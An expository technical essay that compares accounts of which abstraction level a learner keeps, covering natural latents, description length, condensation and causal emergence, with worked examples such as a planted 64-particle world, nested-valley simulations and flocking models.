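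The method can also show that no good latent exists. For the 24 measurements, it rules out any latent for which 9ε_med + 7ε_red is less than 2.13 bits, so even a latent that mediated perfectly would violate strong redundancy by at least 0.30 bits. In a planted world, a researcher could run this check before treating a learner's failure to find a natural latent as a flaw in the learner.

This method uses latents with some randomness of their own, so even the complete data do not determine them. In a background note to their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell write that an earlier version relied on such latents and needed an awkward caveat throughout. They report having since proved that whenever a random natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too.

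### The choice of parts decides the level

Every natural latent is relative to a division of the data into parts. The 64-particle world has a different one for each of these divisions:

| The two parts | Approximate natural latent |
|---|---|
| Four particles from one cluster, and the other four | That cluster's bit |
| Four whole clusters, and the other four | G |
| Half the particles of every cluster, and the other half | All eight cluster bits |

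The last two rows divide the same 64 particles into equal halves. The halves share only G if the division keeps each cluster whole, but they share all eight cluster bits if it splits every cluster. Changing only the grouping can therefore move the natural latent from the macro level to the meso level.

The same thing happens in nature. Almost every cell of an oak tree contains that tree's genome, so the genome is close to a natural latent over the tree's cells. The natural latent over all the oaks in a forest is closer to what oaks have in common, and neither latent is more natural than the other.

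The parts can also be moments in time. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system that changes at random, and compare its state now with its state T steps later. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over that time, and the rest no longer depends on its starting value, then that component should be an approximate natural latent between the two moments. In a gas, the latent might be the eddies for a delay of a second and the temperature for a delay of a week. T has much the same effect here as the horizon does in the task account.

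After choosing the parts, a researcher still has to decide which of their properties to include. In an example from the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math*, someone takes a doughnut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. One commenter suggested treating size and flavour as separate variables, which gives a natural latent for size across all three boxes but none for flavour.

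The same commenter warned that a method free to choose the properties will find an abstraction everywhere, because almost any collection of things has some property in common. Given a mixture of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, a good method should detect that they are not all instances of one thing.

### What a small learner needs to know

The two conditions contain no term for the learner's storage, parameters or training examples, so they do not determine which natural latent a small learner will keep.

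Wentworth and Lorell instead argue informally that a system that has to predict some observations from others, and is "bandwidth-limited" somewhere in the process, should often represent natural latents, because they are the smallest latents that mediate. This argument is good when the learner has enough storage but benefits from using less. An exact natural latent between two parts has entropy I(X₁;X₂), and no smaller representation of X₁ could preserve all the information X₁ carries about X₂. But the argument doesn't cover a learner with less storage than that, or one that could divide the world in several ways.

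*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests what to add. It describes natural latents as roughly those that have as much information as possible about each part and as little entropy as possible. It recommends this as an easier way to compute them. Charging λ for each bit of entropy turns it into a rule for a learner with limited storage:

maximize I(X₁;Λ) + … + I(Xₙ;Λ) − λH(Λ)

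Suppose k of the parts contain exact copies of a bit. Storing the bit adds k to the sum and incurs a penalty of λ, so it is worth storing when k is greater than λ. When λ is nearly as large as the number of parts, the learner keeps only what almost every part contains, much as strong redundancy requires. When λ is slightly above 1, it keeps anything that at least two parts share, as with weak redundancy. When λ is below 1, it keeps even details found in only one part.

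The redundancy account now predicts that, as the charge falls and storage grows, the learner will add information in order of how widely the world repeats it. With the 64 particles as parts, it should learn G first, then how individual clusters differ from G, and finally the copying errors of single particles. The theorems about natural latents do not imply this order, so a different order would be evidence against the extended rule but not against the theorems.

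With this charge, the redundancy account becomes a version of the task account in which predicting each part is a separate task and all tasks matter equally. This makes it more specific than the task account, but the equal weights are hard to defend because a real learner sees some parts of the world far more than others. Wentworth has suggested, as a starting point, that a latent spread over more of space and time is more likely to matter to any given learner, unless the learner has reason to expect repeated contact with something local.

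The rule also counts only storage, so it would treat the parity of the particles and their majority as needing the same resources, although a single threshold unit can compute the majority but not the parity. One reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* hoped for a theorem about agents with limited computing power that would predict which parts of their models stay the same as they see more data. The reviewer called it an open question which properties of environments and agents lead to many natural latents.

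### Who chooses the parts?

If the choice of parts decides the level, convergence may depend on learners already looking at the world in the same way. Stakenborg (2026) develops this objection in *An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality*. Stakenborg accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes the further claim that the important features of reality have this form and that any sufficiently capable intelligence will find them.

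One of its arguments is that temperature does not summarize any single microscopic property. In an ideal gas, temperature corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, but in solids and radiation it corresponds to something quite different. The redundancy account can answer this argument because it requires the regions of a given container to agree on a value, whatever microscopic property it corresponds to, and to be independent of one another once that value is known. Regions full of radiation could meet these conditions just as well as regions full of gas.

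Stakenborg also argues that even the gas example involves choices that the microscopic physics does not determine. Chan, Lang and Jenner make this worry precise. If two particles on a line are either both near +1 or both near −1, with some independent noise in each position, then either position reveals which side they are on, so the side is close to a natural latent. But physicists also describe pairs of particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint then reveals the side, so the redundancy disappears.

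A participant in the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math* replies that the causal structure of the world naturally divides it into small local pieces of space and time. A learner's sensors are local too, so it has to start from something like this division. Locality is a good reason to prefer the two positions to the midpoint, which combines information from two places. But the participant concedes that the pieces can still be larger or smaller, and their size often determines the level of abstraction.

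Locality doesn't help divide the 64-particle world into parts, because its particles have no positions. A division that cuts through every cluster is as legitimate as one that runs between clusters. To test the redundancy account fairly, the designer of a planted world would have to place the particles in a space or specify the parts before training the learner.

Stakenborg also doubts the evidence for convergence, because the networks that researchers compare have mostly learned from data that people produced. Defenders can reply that training on all kinds of data together would produce broader convergence. Stakenborg answers that people chose the instruments and subjects for all of those data, and adds that physical theories for different scales may not merge smoothly, so data from more scales might produce a patchwork of concepts instead of a single system.

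A patchwork would count heavily against the strongest claims of convergence, but much less against the redundancy account, which already expects different latents for different parts. The theorem about Alice and Bob would still hold for learners that agree on the parts and the predictions, but a more capable learner might not divide the world into the same parts as people do.

A reader replied to Stakenborg with informal results that partly support each side. The reader trained the same type of network to learn which items tend to occur close together in a sequence. When the network could memorise its texts, it reached 97 per cent accuracy in training, but nothing it learned transferred to new material. With too much text to memorise, its accuracy fell to about 43 per cent, but it formed concepts that did transfer. Shuffling the order of the data removed 95 per cent of the signal, which suggests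 the network had learned something about sequences and not just overall frequencies. These results fit the idea that limited capacity encourages abstraction, but they come from a comment, and the reader did not measure mediation or redundancy.

### Evidence from trained networks

Chan, Lang and Jenner also complained that nobody had run major experiments and that the early theorems mostly described infinite limits. A theory about what survives at infinite distance would miss a gear's speed of rotation, which matters to someone standing beside the gear but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems largely address the complaint about infinite limits, because they apply to a finite number of parts and state their errors in bits. The coin and the 24 measurements are calculations about known distributions with no learner involved, so they don't address the lack of experiments.

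*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of experiment. It looks for causal abstractions, high-level models whose interventions match corresponding interventions on the low-level system. It doesn't need an expert to propose the high-level model first. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on a small network trained on a divisibility task. One factor it found in the network had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the network might plausibly use. On a different measure of agreement, two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32, while negative controls scored no more than 0.14.

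The researchers warn that the lower scores are hard to interpret, because the network may have solved the problem with a shortcut, such as a rule that works only for numbers up to a million. The study shows that a method can recover some high-level structure without being given that structure in advance. The study doesn't test natural latents, since a factor can affect a network's output without being recoverable from several separate parts of the input.

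## The simplicity account: keep what shortens the description

The task and redundancy accounts count what a learner stores about each sample, but not what it stores about how the world is organised. A cluster bit is useful only if the learner has also stored which eight particles belong to the cluster, and that takes up space too. The simplicity account counts both, so a level is worth keeping if it shortens the whole description, including the part that explains the level.

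### Model bits and data bits

The description has two parts:

total length = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data D using M. An observation that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so data that the model predicts well take few bits. The best model has the smallest total, L(M) + L(D|M).

The description length has to include both the model and the data encoded with it. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) gives the example of the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed file of Wikipedia text. If only the compressed file counted, an entrant could submit an empty file and a decompression program that contained the whole text. Counting the program's length removes this advantage. At the opposite extreme, a model that treats every bit as a fair coin toss takes almost no space to state but doesn't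 compress the data at all.

Three models of the 64-particle world show how the two parts trade off:

| Model | Bits to state the grouping | Bits per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Every particle is a fair coin | 0 | 64 |
| Every particle is a noisy copy of G | 0 | 44.5 |
| G, then clusters, then particles | 158 | 34.8 |

The third model has to list which particles belong to the same cluster. There are about 2¹⁵⁸ ways to divide 64 particles into eight groups of eight, so the list takes 158 bits. The model saves 9.8 bits per sample compared with the second model, which has only G, so it gives the shorter description once there are at least 17 samples. G is still useful in the third model, because without it each sample would take 38 bits instead of 34.8.

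The particles' own copying errors are random, so no model can shorten their description. They stay in the data part no matter how many samples the learner sees, and the learner never gains by modeling them.

Numerical parameters also add to the length of the description. A learner can estimate a probability from n samples only to within roughly 1/√n, so stating it more precisely is pointless. That leaves about √n distinguishable values, and specifying one takes ½ log₂ n bits.

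In the earlier example, one cluster's bit disagrees with G 12 per cent of the time instead of 10. Giving that cluster its own error rate saves only 0.0026 bits per sample, but it adds 3 bits to specify which of the eight clusters is different and ½ log₂ n bits to state its rate. With 100 samples, this saves 0.3 bits and adds 6.3, while with 10,000 samples it saves 26 bits and adds 9.6. The two amounts are equal at a little over 3,000 samples.

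A real regularity shortens the description of the data by an amount proportional to the number of samples, while the length needed to state the regularity is fixed or grows only logarithmically. The shortest description therefore uses a coarse model when there is little data and a finer one as data accumulate. The learner is limited here by the number of training examples, not by storage.

### Three valleys with four dips each

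Li (2026), in *What should we forget?*, applied a penalty of this kind to a simulated world with two built-in levels of structure. The world is a ring of 120 positions, or microstates. A particle hops at random between neighbouring positions over a landscape with three wide valleys, each containing four smaller dips. It escapes from a dip fairly quickly but rarely leaves a valley. The effect of its starting dip within a valley fades over about 67 to 131 steps, while the effect of its starting valley lasts for about 18,000.

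Each candidate model divides the ring into r equal stretches and treats each as one group. From 3,000 pairs of earlier and later positions, it estimates the probability of moving from each group to every other group over a chosen horizon. To forecast a position, it predicts the later group and then spreads the probability within that group according to how often the particle visits each position. Li tried 14 values of r between 1 and 60, at horizons from 1 step to 50,000, and averaged the results over 12 runs. The score was the average of −ln p on new data, where p is the probability the model gave to the particle's actual later position. The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

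Without any charge for the size of the model, twelve groups (one per dip) gave the best predictions at horizons from 20 to 500 steps. Li then added this penalty to the score:

r(r − 1)/2 × ln(n)/n

A table of moves between r groups has r rows, each with r − 1 free numbers because its probabilities must add up to 1. That makes r(r − 1) free numbers in all. Each adds ½ ln n nats to the description, and dividing the total by n gives the penalty per transition. For n = 3,000, the penalty is 0.008 nats for three groups, 0.176 for twelve and 4.72 for sixty. The penalty for sixty groups is almost as large as the 4.79-nat loss from guessing blindly among all 120 positions.

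With the penalty, the best number of groups was always three or twelve, the two levels that Li had planted. Twelve was best at horizons below 50 steps and three from 100 steps onwards. The twelve-group model scores better overall only if it predicts better than the three-group model by more than 0.168 nats per transition. Knowing the particle's dip as well as its valley can improve prediction by at most about 1.39 nats (ln 4), and at short horizons the improvement is easily large enough. It shrinks at longer horizons because the particle's position depends less on which dip it started in. At 500 steps the twelve-group model still predicts slightly better, but by less than 0.168 nats.

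This is good evidence that a penalty on model size can select planted levels and reject the groupings between them. It is weaker evidence about a learner that has to find the levels unaided. Li placed the group boundaries on the ridges between dips, so the simulation tested only how many groups to use.

The penalty also differs slightly from a two-part description length. A two-part code measures the data bits on the same data used to fit the model, and the model bits discourage overfitting. Li scored predictions on new data, where an overfitted model already does badly, so the penalty acts more like an extra term for the storage the table needs. The penalty also omits the frequencies within each group, but this hardly matters. Three groups need 117 frequencies and twelve need 108, so including them would narrow the gap from 0.168 nats to about 0.156.

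Li changed the horizon but kept the number of pairs at 3,000, so the simulation doesn't directly show the effect of more data, but the formula implies that it would be large. With 300 pairs, the twelve-group model would need an advantage of 1.20 nats, close to the most it could have. With 300,000 pairs, it would need only 0.0026 nats, and it should remain the better choice at longer horizons.

### When the shorter memory makes more mistakes

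Description length counts every bit equally, regardless of which mistake that bit would prevent. But some mistakes may matter much more than others to a learner that has to act, as another of Li's simulations shows.

The simulation used a Willshaw memory, a grid of on-off switches that links cues to responses. Storing an experience turns on the switch wherever an active cue unit meets an active response unit. Each of the six kinds of response had four clusters of cues, and every experience was a noisy version of one of these patterns. One strategy stored every experience, while another grouped experiences that called for the same response and stored only the groups.

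Storing everything filled the grid with noise. At the heaviest load, this method had a false-alarm rate of 14.8 per cent, compared with about 0.01 per cent for grouping, which also needed 87.3 per cent less structure. But grouping discarded useful detail along with the noise, so storing everything did better at every load when Li weighted false alarms and misses equally. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, grouping overtook storing everything at about 1,500 experiences and ended with an error of 0.057, compared with 0.123.

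These figures imply that at the heaviest load, grouping missed about 34 per cent of cases, while storing everything missed almost none. Grouping was therefore worthwhile only if a false alarm counted at least 2.3 times as much as a miss. The learner didn't need to know the categories in advance, because a procedure that merged cue clusters with matching outcomes had an error within 0.02 of that for a grouping Li supplied.

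Li then tried a modern Hopfield memory, which stores the cue and the response separately. Grouping merged the responses but kept all 24 cue clusters apart. Grouping did better at every load, even with equal costs, and at the heaviest load it needed 24 stored patterns instead of 1,536. The finding that compression helps only under heavy load and unequal costs therefore applies to the Willshaw memory, not to compression in general. Li's explanation is that a learner should merge situations by their consequences but still recognise them by their details. The two simulations also differed in their noise and in the form of their cues, so the comparison doesn't prove that keeping cues and responses separate made the difference.

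### Condensation: arranging a description so that it can answer questions

The shortest description of some data may be useless as a set of concepts, because compression typically mixes everything together and a reader has to unpack the whole file to answer a question about one line. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory called condensation, which measures how much of a description the reader has to retrieve for each question. Demski compares it to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook whose label matches any of a visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched small.

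Formally, the theory starts with some given variables X₁ to Xₙ, which represent the answers to possible questions. Each latent Y_S has a label S, the set of given variables it helps to determine. The latents whose labels include Xᵢ must together be enough to reconstruct Xᵢ exactly. For a question about a set A of variables, the conditioned score is:

score(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all latents whose labels strictly contain S)

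The sum covers every label S that overlaps A. Conditioning on the broader latents is justified because the clerk always fetches their notebooks too. The score is at least H(X_A), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every question.

*Elementary condensation* (2026) works through a small example. A fair coin chooses between animals and tools, and then each of three words is one of two from that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). The topic takes 1 bit and each choice of word takes 1 bit. The table compares three ways to store the result, by the number of bits a reader has to fetch:

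| Question | Minimum | One compressed block | Each word stored whole | Topic stored once, plus word choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Any two words | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The compressed block and the last arrangement both take 4 bits in total, so plain description length doesn't distinguish them. Condensation ranks the last one higher because it has a separate latent for the topic. The labels matter as much as the contents. If the topic's label covered only the second and third words, answering a question about the first two would take 4 bits instead of 3.

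Condensation makes it easier than natural latents do to describe several levels at once. In *A summary of condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) use an example of 36 points on a plane, drawn from four clusters that form two groups. A model with latents for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' common shape comes close to the minimum for most questions. A model that generates all 36 points from a single block of random numbers does well only on questions about all the points together. Gillen and Chiang also prove that, in an approximate condensation, the latents shared by at least two members of any set of variables form a weak natural latent for that set. One condensation therefore supplies weak natural latents for many subsets of the given variables, although someone still has to choose those variables.

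Like the natural latent theorem, the theory gives a condition under which two learners' latents agree. If the learners have perfect condensations, each latent in one, together with all the broader latents above it, has the same information as its counterpart in the other. Perfection is demanding because each given variable must reveal every latent that contributes to it. In the 64-particle world, the answer to a question about one particle has an entropy of 1 bit, but the clerk has to fetch G, the cluster bit and the copying error, which total 1.94 bits. For a question about all 64 particles, the planted latents are almost perfect.

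Eisenstat has since worked on weaker conditions, which are hardest to satisfy at the meso level. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) uses the example of a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for a single branch. If the tree is far larger than the branch, a viewer can infer the overall shape without looking at the branch, so the two latents are clearly distinct. If the branch makes up much of the tree, the viewer has to look at it to learn the tree's shape, so the two latents share information. Two learners' latents may then no longer match one to one, although a small set of latents in either description can still determine each latent in the other. Magnets near their critical temperature are an extreme case, because they contain regions within regions at every size. Planted worlds with a large gap between levels, such as the factor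 of eight in the 64-particle world, are comparatively easy.

The new conditions also had no clear connection to compression. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) partly connects the two by proving that a score close to the minimum guarantees two of the three conditions. The first is that enough of the given variables reveal each latent, and the second is that the broader latents explain what the narrower ones have in common. The converse needs a stronger version of the first condition.

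*Elementary condensation* also reports a test on a planted hierarchy of seven yes-or-no causes. One affected all eight items in a sequence, two affected four items each, and four affected a pair each. A sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the improvement in score that the true causes gave. The best threshold for counting a feature as active was 15 per cent of samples, the same rate at which the planted causes occurred. This suggests that the score can reward a good decomposition, but it isn't evidence that learners converge, because the post doesn't test whether two high-scoring decompositions agree.

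Condensation offers limited help for a learner that has to drop a level. Its latents must reconstruct every given variable, so no information is lost, and storage carries no penalty. Demski suggests adding a penalty for storage. If only storage were penalized, the best arrangement would be one compressed block, and if only retrieval were penalized, it would be a separate answer to every question. Shared abstractions might be useful when both are penalized, but this is a proposal for a theory and not yet a prediction.

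### Short in which language?

Description length depends on the language used, so a different language can favour a different level. The 158 bits for the clusters assume a language in which every grouping takes equally long to state. If the particles instead arrive in order, cluster by cluster, and the language has a short expression for "consecutive blocks of eight", the grouping takes only a few bits, and the meso level is worth including from the first sample.

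Li's penalty depends on a similar choice. Because the three valleys on the ring are identical, a language that can express repetition needs only 44 transition probabilities instead of 132 for twelve groups, and 2 instead of 6 for three groups. This reduces the advantage the finer model needs from 0.168 nats to 0.056, so it would win at somewhat longer horizons.

The usual reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate. As Demski explains, any general-purpose programming language can imitate a better code by including a decoder for it. Its descriptions are then longer by at most the length of the decoder, which is the same for a hundred samples or a million.

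This reply works well for strong regularities. If a change of language adds c bits to the description of a level that saves s bits per sample, the learner adopts that level about c/s samples later. For the clusters, 158 extra bits delay adoption by about 16 samples. For the cluster with the unusual error rate, even 100 extra bits delay it by about 38,000. The reply is weakest when data are scarce, which is when the simplicity account most clearly favors a coarse model. A researcher who wants a definite prediction has to fix the language before seeing the result.

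The problem also arises with real tools. In another test in *Elementary condensation*, the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared at the start of a prompt. The sparse autoencoder did worse than principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Each method could use four yes-or-no features. Each autoencoder feature picked out a single word and was active about 2 per cent of the time, so the four together could convey at most 0.57 bits. Each principal component feature picked out about a fifth of the words, so those four could convey up to 2.9 bits. The autoencoder did better on the planted hierarchy, where the causes were fairly rare yes-or-no events, so each tool did best when its features had the same form as the causes.

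A code can even hide a level. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70 per cent of the bits are 1s. Each bit carries only 0.88 bits of information, but recording it separately takes at least one whole bit, so knowing the 70 per cent figure does not shorten the description. The learner can either drop this macro-level fact or pack the bits into groups, which means reading more to answer a question about a single bit. The post suggests letting the top latent set probabilities for the others and scoring them accordingly.

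### Does a parameter penalty describe trained networks?

Each model in Li's landscape has its own table of transition probabilities, so a model with more groups has more parameters. A neural network has the same number of parameters whichever level it learns, and ordinary training does not add a penalty for each one. The parameter count therefore cannot explain why a particular network would learn three groups rather than twelve.

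A more promising measure counts only the information needed to specify what the network does. If a network multiplies a hidden unit's output by zero, the weights leading into that unit don't affect its predictions, so a description of its behaviour can leave them out. If b bits are enough to specify the weights that matter for a behaviour, that behaviour occupies about 2⁻ᵇ of all possible weight settings. In a random draw from the settings that fit the data equally well, a behaviour would be twice as likely for each bit cut from its description. A network could therefore tend towards behaviours with short descriptions even without an explicit penalty on length.

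But training starts from particular weights and improves them in small steps rather than drawing a solution at random, so it may never reach the most common kind of solution. The argument gives a reason to expect some bias towards simplicity, but it doesn't establish how strong that bias is.

Simplicity in this sense also differs from simplicity in a programming language. The odd-or-even check takes one short line of code, but no single threshold unit can compute it. The architecture is in effect the description language, so a level that can be described briefly in words may need a long description in weights, or have none at all.

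Li's modern Hopfield memory provides a little evidence that a preference for coarse groups can arise without a penalty on parameters. In one version, Li stored every experience separately and varied only how sharply retrieval favoured the closest match. When retrieval was too blunt, it blended memories that needed different responses, and when it was too sharp, it reproduced the noise in single experiences. The error was lowest in between, where retrieval averaged over similar memories much as an explicit group would. Li found the best setting by trying a range of values, so this doesn't show that a network would learn it in training.

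After the small language model in *Elementary condensation* was trained on the three-word data, a probe could read the topic from its activations with perfect accuracy. This fits the simplicity account, but it also fits the task account, because information about the topic helps the model predict the next word. Experiments with people in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* (Wu, 2025) support a link between compression and abstraction more directly. They suggest that people use repeated abstract patterns to remember sequences more efficiently and carry those patterns over to new sequences.

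Scrambling the order of the particles would be a more telling test. A convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring inputs, so it has something close to "consecutive blocks" built into its architecture. If the simplicity account is right about such networks, shuffling the 64 particles into one fixed random order should increase the number of training examples the network needs to learn the clusters. The same shuffle should make no difference to a fully connected network, whose architecture doesn't distinguish neighbouring inputs from distant ones. The redundancy account doesn't predict this contrast, since the shuffle doesn't change the information that the particles share.

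## The self-prediction account: keep the level that forecasts itself

On the self-prediction account, a level is worth keeping if its present state is enough to predict its own future, whatever the learner's task. The choice of level depends on how the world changes from one moment to the next.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the Ehrenfest model, a simplified gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. Suppose there are 40 molecules and the chosen one always moves. If 30 are on the left, the number on the left falls to 29 with probability 30/40 and rises to 31 with probability 10/40. Knowing which 30 molecules are on the left would not improve this forecast, so the count is closed.

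A yes-or-no record of whether most of the molecules are on the left is not closed. With 21 on the left, the next move has a 21 in 40 chance of ending the majority. With 30 on the left, the majority will last at least nine more moves. A learner that stores only "yes" cannot tell these situations apart.

Rosas and colleagues compare a closed level to software. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the details of the transistors. A learner can likewise simulate a closed level without tracking finer details. One of their practical examples is a simulation of refugees moving between camps. Under certain conditions, the numbers of people in each camp form a closed level, so a researcher can simulate those numbers without simulating each person. The computing required then depends mainly on the number of camps, not the number of people.

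### Three kinds of closure

Let X be the micro state and Z a coarse-graining of it. Z has informational closure if the history of X adds nothing to a forecast of Z that already uses the history of Z:

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

When the left side is above zero, it gives the number of bits by which the level falls short of closure.

When a world's next state depends only on its present one, a grouping of micro states gives a closed level if all the micro states in each group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. For example, in a world with states a, b and c, merging a and b gives a closed level if both are equally likely to move to c. Li's nested landscape meets this condition only approximately, because a particle near a ridge is more likely to leave its valley than one at the bottom.

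Causal closure, like causal abstraction, concerns interventions. To define it, Rosas and colleagues build two models of Z. Both group together histories that lead to the same forecast for Z, but one uses histories of Z and the other uses histories of X. If both models make the same distinctions, Z is causally closed, and setting the value of Z gives as much control over its future as setting every detail of X. They prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent. The word "causal" applies literally only if the researcher observes the whole system. Otherwise the result is about prediction.

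Computational closure holds if grouping the states of the model built from X's history produces the model built from Z's history. For any coarse-graining that depends only on the present micro state, informational closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse.

A world with four states shows why. States 1 and 3 lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, while states 2 and 4 lead to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. Suppose we merge 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. The sequence of As and Bs then looks exactly like fair coin tosses, so the best model of it has a single state. Grouping all the states of the finer model produces that one state, so the level is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the current micro state can predict the next letter with certainty. A learner that sees only the letters lacks one bit of information about each next letter, and it can't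 discover this from its own data.

### Too many closed levels

Closed levels can be nested. For example, a walker might move at random around a network of tightly linked communities, two with 10 nodes and three with 20. Links within a community all have the same strength, and links between communities are all equally weak. The walker's exact node is the micro level, its community is a closed meso level, and the size of its community is a closed macro level. If one node had extra links to other communities, its community would no longer be closed, because a walker at that node would be more likely to leave.

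Closure rules out most coarse-grainings, of which there are 52 for five states and 115,975 for ten. But some closed levels are not useful. A stream of pure noise is closed because nothing can improve a forecast of it, and two copies of the same process count as two closed levels. Rosas and colleagues deal with both cases by comparing the models instead of the coarse-grainings. The model of the noise has a single state, as does the model of a description that ignores everything, and the two copies have equivalent models.

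Many closed levels still remain. In the Ehrenfest gas, the location of any single molecule is closed, and so is the count for any subset of the molecules. The account needs a further standard to choose among them.

### Flocks, gliders and a test for emergence

One possible standard is that a level should contain information that none of its parts has alone. Researchers often test this idea on two simulations in which simple parts form larger groups.

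Craig Reynolds's flocking model consists of "boids", artificial birds that follow three rules. Each boid steers towards the centre of the flock (aggregation), away from its nearest neighbour (avoidance) and in the same direction as its neighbours (alignment).

John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is on itself and exactly two neighbours are. Some patterns keep their form under these rules. A glider, for example, cycles through four phases and moves one square diagonally every four steps. The rules apply only to cells, so gliders are a level that nobody wrote directly into the rules.

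Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, propose a criterion for such cases. Let V be a macro feature now, V′ the same feature later, and X₁ to Xₙ the parts now:

Ψ = I(V;V′) − [I(X₁;V′) + … + I(Xₙ;V′)]

The first term measures how well the feature predicts itself, and the bracket adds up how well each part predicts it alone. If Ψ is above zero, the feature has predictive information that no single part has, which the researchers call causal emergence. Two other quantities describe its effect on the parts:

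- **Γ** is the most information that V gives about the future of any one part. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, the feature predicts its own future but not that of any individual part. This is causal decoupling.
- **Δ** compares what V reveals about the future of a part with the sum of what each present part reveals about it, and takes the largest difference. A positive value indicates downward causation, in which the whole influences a part in a way that no single part explains.

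Suppose a row of bits is redrawn at random at each step, except that its parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) stays the same 90 per cent of the time. The parity carries 0.531 bits of information about its own future, and no single bit carries any information about the parity's future, so Ψ is 0.531 and Γ is zero. In the Ehrenfest gas, Ψ is about 2.1 bits for the total count and zero for the location of one molecule. Both are closed, but the criterion gives a reason to prefer the count.

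In the Game of Life, the researchers aimed two self-sustaining patterns at each other on a grid of 225 cells and ran the rules for 1,000 steps. The macro feature was a list of the types of pattern present. Its information about its own future was 0.99, and Ψ was 0.58. Γ was only 0.009, so the list carried almost no information about any one cell. This is good evidence that the patterns form a level of their own, but it doesn't show that a learner would discover that level, because the researchers supplied the list of types.

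The flocking test used 10 boids, with the flock's centre of mass as the feature. Ψ was positive only when avoidance was moderate. When avoidance was strong, the boids scattered and the centre became hard to predict. Without avoidance, they circled a slowly moving centre that was easy to predict, but the bracket was even larger because each boid also gave information about the centre.

### Counting the same information ten times

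The low score for the circling flock reveals a bias in the criterion, which subtracts information shared by all the parts once for each part. Suppose that three parts are copies of one bit that never changes, and that V is the same bit. V and each of the parts provide the same 1 bit of information about V's future, so Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. With 10 boids, the formula subtracts such shared information 10 times. A negative Ψ is therefore inconclusive, as Rosas, Mediano and colleagues acknowledged.

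In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add the excess back. Their first correction is n − 1 times the information that all n parts share about V′. In the example, it adds 2 × 1 and brings Ψ to zero, which is right because V provides no information that a single part doesn't. Further corrections account for information that smaller groups of parts share.

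They repeated the flocking simulations with the original settings and also analysed recordings of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish:

| System | Original Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids, strong avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

With all the corrections, the circling flock scored highest and the peak at moderate avoidance disappeared. The original finding that emergence is greatest between order and disorder may therefore have been caused by the repeated subtraction. Sas and colleagues want to test more closely spaced settings before drawing a firm conclusion. They also report that smaller groups of boids shared very little extra information, which makes it unclear why the later corrections changed the ranking.

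Researchers disagree about how to measure the shared information that the correction requires. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount that any one part provides. If two boids each gave half a bit about different aspects of the flock's future, this measure would count half a bit as shared, and the correction would add back too much. They note that other measures usually give similar results. A positive value of the original Ψ is still the safer finding, because it doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

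Even the corrected criterion conflicts with the redundancy account. A strongly redundant latent can be determined from any single part, so it can't contain information that each part lacks. The three copied bits, for example, have an exact natural latent but a corrected Ψ of zero. Closure doesn't conflict with redundancy, because a bit that never changes is also closed.

### Searching for the level with effective information

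Ψ can only test a macro feature that someone has proposed, but effective information offers a way to search for one. It is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when an experimenter sets the present state to each possible value equally often. It is high when different present states reliably lead to different next states.

In *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, Balduzzi (2011) applies a related measure to gliders. The measure is calculated for one particular outcome. For a deterministic rule, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to inputs that produce that outcome. A 3×3 patch of cells has 512 possible patterns, so an outcome that only one of them produces has a value of 9 bits.

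Balduzzi fixed a glider in one patch and measured how much it depended on another patch 20 steps earlier. The dependence was highest when the earlier patch lay on the glider's path, and zero when that patch was too far away to affect it. Balduzzi then merged all the patterns in the earlier patch that had the same effect on the later one. As the two patches moved further apart, the 512 patterns fell into five classes. Four were the phases of the glider, and the fifth contained everything that had the same effect as a blank patch. This method derived the glider level from the dynamics without a list of patterns, but it is also an example of the task account because Balduzzi chose a distant patch as the target.

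Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence compares effective information across levels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, give an example of a system with eight states. The system moves at random among the first seven, but if it starts in the eighth, it stays there. Its effective information is a little over half a bit. Merging the first seven states into one leaves two coarse states, and the system always stays in the one where it starts. This raises the effective information to 1 bit. On Hoel's theory, emergence has occurred because the coarser level has the higher value.

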